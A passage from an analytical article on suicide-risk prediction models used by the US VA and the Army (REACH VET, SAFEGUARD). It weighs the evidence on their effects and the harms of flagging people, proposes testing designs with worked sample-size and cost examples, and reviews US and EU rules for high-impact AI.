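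There is fairly good evidence that prediction can be improved. Nassif and colleagues report that VA's model for hospitalized patients identified nearly three times as many people who later died by suicide as REACH VET's did, when both selected the same number of people. It is less clear that a standard intervention would solve the remaining problems. VA has also sent people who called the Veterans Crisis Line caring letters, which are brief supportive messages that had reduced suicide deaths in a randomized trial. According to MDedge, a study of 186,514 callers found that the letters were associated with more use of outpatient mental health care, but found no association with suicide-related events or deaths from all causes. These results resemble REACH VET's.

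Low statistical power is the best supported of these explanations because it follows from the studies' own numbers, though the others may also be true. But a study's inability to detect a small benefit is not evidence that the benefit exists, and the estimates at six and 12 months were slightly unfavorable. Both evaluations predate REACH VET 2.0, which may select different veterans.

### What this means for someone who is flagged

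A veteran flagged by the original model could expect a little more outpatient care, a somewhat lower chance of psychiatric admission and probably a lower chance of a suicide attempt. These are real benefits, but research had not shown that the program reduced the risk of death.

Public accounts of the program have not always matched this evidence. David Shulkin, the former VA secretary, told Government Executive that research had shown REACH VET making a real difference "in saving veterans lives". VA's chief technology officer, Charles Worthington, was more careful, telling Congress in September 2025 that the program had identified more than 130,000 veterans, "improving outpatient care and reducing suicide attempts" (Nextgov). The 2021 evaluation supports that statement, but Worthington left out the results on deaths, which Dent and colleagues had already published. McCarthy, who worked on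 both evaluations, reports the negative findings on deaths plainly in his slides.

Neither evaluation measured the possible harms of being flagged, such as unwelcome calls, worry afterward or less trust in VA. The rise in completed appointments suggests that flagged veterans did not, on average, withdraw from care, but a minority may have done so. The figure for missed appointments covers only patients who had appointments both before and after entry, so it excludes veterans who stopped making appointments after the call.

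This makes it hard to say whether the program did more good than harm for the people it flagged. If a call usually does only slight harm, as the ward survey of veterans suggests, then 20 to 50 fewer attempts per 1,000 people would easily outweigh that harm. The same results are much weaker evidence for showing flags to commanders, because REACH VET's benefits came from clinicians who reviewed a patient's care and offered more of it, which a commander who sees a soldier's records cannot do. SAFEGUARD is a closer test for soldiers, but Health.mil reported in August 2026 that its trials were still enrolling.

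## Testing the trade-offs before deployment

VA had been flagging veterans for more than four years before it published an evaluation of the effects. Before flagging anyone, an institution can check the model against old records, run it without showing staff the results, and interview people the model is likely to flag. If the results are good, it can try the model in a randomized pilot and then release it in stages. The cheapest and safest tests come first, so a bad result can end the project before it affects many people.

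### Old records and silent runs

A retrospective check applies the model to past records and compares its flags with what happened next. The outcome has to be as rare in the test data as in real life. Suppose a model flags 45% of people who later attempt suicide and 5% of everyone else, close to the averages in Spittal and colleagues' review. In a data set where half the people attempted suicide, its PPV would be 90%. Among 100,000 soldiers, 400 of whom attempt suicide in a year, it would flag 180 of the 400 and 4,980 others, for a PPV of 3.5%.

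The institution should repeat the check for each group it cares about and report the margins of error. If women made 80 of the 400 attempts, the estimate of the model's sensitivity for women could be off by about 11 percentage points. With that margin, the institution could detect a model that misses nearly all women at risk, but couldn't confirm that a model works equally well for both sexes.

Testing on old records can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A clinician may enter a diagnosis a week after a suicide attempt and date it to the day of the attempt. A model tested on that record would appear to have predicted the attempt, although the diagnosis wasn't yet in the record when the prediction would have been made.

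A silent run avoids this problem. The model scores current soldiers or patients, but the institution stores the scores where no clinician or commander can see them. Staff learn whether data arrive on time, how many people the model flags and whether its probabilities are still accurate. Nassif and colleagues report that two of SAFEGUARD's models already run every day, so a silent run is technically feasible. In six months, a silent run covering 100,000 soldiers would include about 200 attempts. If the model flagged 60 of the soldiers who made them beforehand, its true sensitivity would probably be between 24% and 36%.

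The silent run also provides a baseline for measuring harm. While nobody knows the scores, the institution can record how many high-scoring soldiers go onto restricted duty, stop visiting the clinic or leave the Army.

The drawback is that the institution may hold the name of someone in danger and do nothing. It could seal the names until the follow-up period ends, so that nobody knowingly ignores a warning, but this wouldn't help a soldier whom a call would have saved. Not acting on the flags is easier to defend while nobody knows whether they help, as long as ordinary care continues and the run is short.

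### Interviews and joint design

Neither test shows how people will react to a flag. Interviews with people likely to be flagged can reveal harms the designers haven't thought of. A soldier may know, for example, that everyone in the company notices who leaves for the clinic on Tuesday afternoons. The interviewers should come from outside the chain of command and seek out people who avoid military clinics or left the Army after treatment. Thirty interviews can't show how common a harm is, though, and people often misjudge how they would react.

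Joint design gives the people who may be flagged some influence over the program. Nassif and colleagues used feedback from service members to develop Level Up, SAFEGUARD's skills class for new arrivals. An institution could also ask for feedback on harder questions, such as which records the model may use, who may see the result, and how many damaged careers would be too many for each suicide attempt prevented.

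### SAFEGUARD's three trials

A randomized pilot can show what a program causes, because chance decides who gets it. SAFEGUARD is running three such trials with soldiers.

| | Level Up | Life Force | Pathfinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 5,000 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Soldiers | New arrivals at Fort Hood | Soldiers at Fort Hood with high predicted risk | Soldiers recently discharged from psychiatric hospital care |
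| Comparison | One session of bystander training | Control group without the training | Usual care |
| Main subjects of study | Suicidal and other harmful behavior, mental health | Mental toughness, harmful or high-risk behavior | Suicidal behavior |
| Follow-up surveys | 1, 3 and 6 months | 6 and 12 months | 6 and 12 months |
| Career outcomes listed | Job performance, leaving the Army | Performance, readiness and career plans | None |
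| Trust or later disclosure listed | No | No | No |

Level Up begins with a 90-minute group session. Soldiers then get an app for up to a year, four weeks of messages from a coach and optional online sessions. The summary of its registration on FindATrial lists surveys up to six months, whereas Nassif and colleagues plan to measure suicidal behavior over 12 months in all three trials. Army records could cover the remaining months. Level Up takes soldiers at every level of risk, so it can't test the effects of flagging a soldier.

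The Life Force trial uses a model to select soldiers, then assigns them to a training or control group. It excludes soldiers who plan to leave the Army, move to another base or deploy within 12 months. This makes follow-up easier, but it also removes many of the soldiers whose next assignment a flag might affect.

Pathfinding pairs soldiers with a mental health professional, called a guide, who works separately from their treatment team. The guide holds four 45-minute sessions by phone or video and up to ten shorter ones over six months. A relative or friend can take part. Clinical Trials Finder's *Evaluation of a Telehealth Case Management Intervention to Prevent Suicide Among Soldiers* gives the trial's start date as February 24, 2026. The trial excludes soldiers who screen positive for suicidal behavior after discharge, so its results may not apply to some soldiers at the greatest risk.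 The researchers will examine Army administrative data, which could show discharges from service, but the summary doesn't list such discharges as an outcome.

None of the trials' public descriptions mentions measuring whether soldiers trust military clinicians less afterward or become less willing to report suicidal thoughts. The researchers could study this at little extra cost. In all three trials, they ask soldiers about past suicidal behavior in a research survey, and the Army asks about suicidal thoughts in its annual health assessment. If the researchers also asked about suicidal thoughts, a growing gap between the two sets of answers would suggest that soldiers were hiding more from the Army.

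### Randomizing the flag

Even with those questions added, Life Force and Pathfinding could not show what being flagged does to a soldier. In Life Force, the model selects both the soldiers who get the training and those who don't. Let Y(f, t) be the average outcome for high-scoring soldiers, where f is 1 if someone flags them and t is 1 if they get the program. The trial estimates

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

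which is the effect of the program on soldiers who have already been flagged. The effect of the flag alone is

Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

and no group in the trial provides Y(0, 0).

Suppose 15% of high-scoring soldiers would leave the Army within a year if nobody flagged them, and being flagged raises this to 17%. If the training has no effect on careers, 17% of both groups will leave. The trial will correctly show that the training did no harm, but it will not detect the 20 careers lost for every 1,000 soldiers flagged.

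Pathfinding has a similar limit, because both groups in the trial are on the Army's high-risk list. As part of usual care, the Army places every soldier discharged from a psychiatric hospital on that list for at least 30 days. VA is also running a trial that assigns high-risk veterans to usual care with or without intensive case management, which again tests the treatment but not the flag.

To measure the effect of the flag, researchers would have to randomize who sees it. The model could score soldiers who consented to the trial, and researchers could randomly assign those above the threshold to three groups. During the trial, nobody would see the first group's scores, a clinician would see the second group's, and both a clinician and a commander would see the third group's. Comparing the second group with the first would measure the full effect of a clinical flag, including the care it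 leads to. Comparing the third with the second would measure the added effect of telling a commander.

Researchers would be withholding warnings about soldiers at high risk, which is an obvious objection to the trial. But if no trial or program existed, nobody would receive those warnings either, and without the trial nobody would learn whether they help. Soldiers in the unseen group would keep their ordinary care, and anyone who reported suicidal thoughts would get help immediately. The commander group would be hard to justify unless the Army already intended to show flags to commanders, because it exposes soldiers to possible harm to their careers.

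Randomizing individuals would still miss harm to soldiers whom the model never flags. A soldier who hears about the program may avoid the clinic to keep a low score. Researchers could detect this by introducing the program in some companies and not others, then surveying everyone in both groups.

### Staged release and stopping rules

If the pilot goes well, the institution can add a few bases at a time. If it chooses the order at random, it can use the bases still waiting as a fair comparison. Pilots tend to have enthusiastic staff and extra money, so a staged release may reveal problems that the pilot did not. A staged release can't undo harm to the first people flagged, so the institution should decide in advance what would make it pause. GAO officials similarly told Military Times in June 2026 that agencies should set measures for deciding when to correct or retire an AI system.

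Suppose 10% of high-scoring soldiers went onto restricted duty within a year of the silent run. The Army could pause the release if 120 or more of the first 1,000 flagged soldiers went onto restricted duty within a year. If flagging had no effect, this rule would trigger a needless pause about 2% of the time. If flagging raised the rate to 15%, the rule would trigger a pause more than 99% of the time. A restriction can protect a soldier, so the Army should review the cases after pausing, before anyone decides that the program did harm.

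This kind of rule wouldn't work for deaths. If three in 1,000 high-scoring soldiers would die by suicide in a year without the program, six deaths could easily be due to chance. Reviewers would have to investigate each death.

### An example with 100,000 soldiers

A worked example shows how the threshold can depend on whose losses the institution counts. Suppose an army of 100,000 soldiers has 400 suicide attempts a year, some of them fatal, and must decide how many soldiers to flag for follow-up calls. Nassif and colleagues report that the 10% ranked at highest risk by a model for soldiers leaving the Army accounted for nearly 45% of suicidal behavior in the next year. The top 25% in SAFEGUARD's model for health assessments accounted for about 70% of attempts over six months. The example applies both figures to a whole year, and the rest of the curve relating the share of soldiers flagged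 to the share of attempts they account for is invented.

In Ross and colleagues' cost study, an evaluation and follow-up calls cost $172 per person and prevented 17% of attempts. Their standard for good value implies that preventing one attempt is worth about $126,000. The last column of the table is the share of soldiers who would attempt suicide, multiplied by 17% and by $126,000.

| Predicted risk | Soldiers | Attempts without calls | Share who attempt | Attempts prevented by calls | Value of calls per soldier |
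|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 6.8 | $860 |
| Next 4% | 4,000 | 80 | 2.0% | 13.6 | $430 |
| Next 5% | 5,000 | 60 | 1.2% | 10.2 | $260 |
| Next 15% | 15,000 | 100 | 0.7% | 17.0 | $140 |
| Remaining 75% | 75,000 | 120 | 0.2% | 20.4 | $30 |

If the army counted only the $172 for staff time, it would flag the top 10%. The result would be 10,000 flags, including 9,820 false positives, and about 31 fewer attempts a year. The next 15% would not be worth calling, because a call would cost $172 and bring only $140 of benefit.

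Now suppose a flag sometimes ends a soldier's career. The four numbers in this example are invented. Each lost career costs the soldier $100,000 in pay and prospects, and costs the army $50,000 to recruit and train a replacement. A flag raises the chance of losing a career by 0.1 percentage points if only a clinician sees it, and by 0.9 points if a commander sees it too.

| Who sees the flag | Army's cost per flag | Soldier's cost per flag | Whom to flag, counting the army's costs | Whom to flag, counting both |
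|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | $222 | $100 | Top 10% | Top 5% |
| Clinician and commander | $622 | $900 | Top 1% | Nobody |

If only a clinician sees the flags, counting the soldiers' losses cuts the number of flags from 10,000 to 5,000. If a commander sees them too, an army that counted only its own costs would flag 1,000 soldiers, which would prevent about seven attempts and end about nine careers. If it also counts the soldiers' losses, the army should flag nobody.

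The army should not flag the top 1% if a flag raises the chance of losing a career by more than about 0.46 percentage points, or roughly one career for every 220 flags. For the next 4%, the threshold is 0.17 points. If the calls prevented half as many attempts, the army should flag only the top 1% when only a clinician sees the flag, and nobody when a commander sees it, even if the army ignored the soldiers' losses.

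Dollars are a crude way to compare a career with a suicide attempt, and some soldiers would accept nine lost careers to prevent seven attempts. Soldiers could say in the interviews how they weigh the two harms. The army might also add benefits that the table leaves out, such as keeping an unwell soldier off a dangerous mission. Counting these benefits would lead it to flag more people, and the soldiers affected could reasonably ask for evidence that the benefits were real.

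### How many people a pilot needs

The harms in this example are easier to measure than deaths, though some are still difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. The squared difference in the denominator matters most. When an outcome is rare, even a large proportional change is a tiny difference in percentage points, so n becomes enormous.

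| Outcome | Without the flag | With the flag | Soldiers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would tell a military clinician about suicidal thoughts | 50% | 40% | 385 |
| Goes onto restricted duty | 10% | 15% | 683 |
| Attempts suicide | 4% | 3.32% | about 12,000 |
| Dies by suicide | 0.3% | 0.249% | about 165,000 |

The last two rows assume that the program prevents 17% of attempts or deaths. Even if it prevented half of all deaths, a trial would need almost 16,000 soldiers in each group, about 40 times as many as it would need to detect the change in disclosure. In the example, flagging the top 5% and randomizing who sees the flag would put 2,500 soldiers in each of two groups. A trial of that size could detect the changes in disclosure and duty status within a year, but it would be far too small to detect the change in attempts or deaths.

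Researchers have to measure disclosure with an outcome that occurs often. Only 0.2% of soldiers report suicidal thoughts in the Army's annual assessment, and researchers would need about 23,500 soldiers in each group to detect a fall to 0.1%. A confidential survey on whether soldiers would tell a clinician about such thoughts needs far fewer participants, although stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior.

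If researchers randomize whole companies, they need more soldiers, because people in the same company tend to give similar answers. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number surveyed in each company and ρ measures how similar answers are within a company. With 120 soldiers per company and a ρ of 0.02, the 385 soldiers needed on each side become about 1,300, or 11 companies, which an army could easily manage.

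Effects on discharge are much harder to detect. About 300 soldiers in each group would be enough to detect the gap that researchers found between treated and untreated airmen, 24% against 15%. But in the example, a rise of only 0.46 points, from 15% to 15.46%, would change the decision, and detecting that would take about 96,000 soldiers in each group. A pilot could therefore miss a rise in discharges large enough to make the program a mistake. Until years of data exist, it is safer to watch duty restrictions and disclosure, and to limit who sees the flag so that a large effect on careers is unlikely.

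The same formula shows what size of effect SAFEGUARD can detect. Suppose Life Force has 1,200 soldiers in each group and 4% of the control group attempt suicide within a year. The trial would probably detect an effect only if the training cut that rate to about 2%. A reduction that large is possible, since cognitive behavioral therapy reduced attempts by 53% in the trials that Ross and colleagues used.

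Pathfinding has no realistic chance of detecting a difference in deaths between its two groups. Nassif and colleagues estimate that soldiers' suicide risk in the year after psychiatric discharge is more than 14 times the Army average. At the active-duty Army's 2024 rate, that would mean about six suicides among 1,500 soldiers across both groups.

### US rules for high-impact AI

US policy requires federal agencies to do some of this testing. The main rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, health or safety, even when a human oversees the decision. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it assesses patient risk in health care or helps decide whether federal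 workers are promoted, reassigned or dismissed. An official who thinks a particular use in these categories doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing.

Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. The assessment compares the expected benefit with existing practice, describes the data and covers possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system and offer people human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices for systems already in use, and must stop using any that don't comply.

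Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, although people should be able to opt in and out where possible. The officer can also waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver and publish a summary of it.

These rules require an agency to consider harm to the flagged person but not to quantify it. An assessment could mention a risk to privacy without estimating how many people would lose a job or avoid seeing a doctor. The required cost analysis covers direct costs and expected savings, so in the example the army would have to include its $172 for staff time but could omit the soldier's $900. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a flagged person can't enforce it.

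The Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual AI uses in a public inventory, but the testing and assessment rules still apply to it, except in its intelligence agencies. CDAO, the department's digital and AI office, described an internal inventory in a statement about an earlier version of the rules, but soldiers can't consult an internal inventory to find out whether a model scores them.

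The memo excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems to include ones critical to military missions, but generally not ones used for routine administration such as personnel management, so the memo would probably cover a suicide model that runs on medical records. For the excluded systems, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a separate policy within 90 days, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The June memorandum holds commanders accountable for protecting citizens' privacy and civil liberties, but it doesn't direct them to weigh harm to the service members whom a model flags.

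The Army's toolkit is probably exempt from these rules because the memo covers machine learning and excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A dashboard that displays a soldier's debts and prescriptions has no model to test, even though it may put a career at more risk than a score that only a clinician sees.

### VA's AI inventory

VA must publish an inventory of its AI uses. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that VA classified 215 of its 367 listed uses as high-impact. Many of the 367 are plans or discontinued projects. *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) counted only 138 in active use and 72 that VA had retired.

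The inventory lists REACH VET as in use. It also lists a pre-deployment project that would analyze Veterans Crisis Line calls for signs of imminent suicide risk. Neither article gives the classification of either tool. Both tools assess patients' risk, so the memo's presumption should apply to them. VA could argue that the clinician's judgment, not the REACH VET score, is the principal basis for what happens to a veteran. That argument is weak for the decision about whom to contact, because the model selects those veterans.

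For high-impact systems in use, the inventory records whether VA completed steps such as testing, an impact assessment and an appeal process. VA told Military Times that it monitors these systems continuously and discontinues any that it can't bring into compliance. A record that a step was completed doesn't show what the assessment found, or whether anyone asked flagged veterans about harm. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars wanted VA to recheck its systems' accuracy after a month, six months and a year. These checks would detect a decline in accuracy, but they wouldn't measure harm to the veterans a model flags.

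### Impact assessments under the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private organizations that provide public services, to assess certain high-risk systems before first using them. They must identify the groups of people a system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to each group. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

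This duty was to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the timetable. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on December 2, 2027. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its provider substantially modifies it, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A public hospital could therefore keep using an older model for several years before these duties applied.

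Some risk-flagging models may never need an Article 27 assessment. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and systems employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal. A model that only suggests which patients to call might fall outside both. If regulators treat it as a medical device, it can be high-risk under a different part of the Act, where Article 27 does not apply. Those rules start on August 2, 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so a European army could build a model like SAFEGUARD's without this assessment.

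Where Article 27 applies, a hospital or agency would have to write down that a flag could lead to someone losing a job or discourage them from seeking care. It would not have to measure how often either happened, or show that flagging helped the people flagged more than it harmed them.
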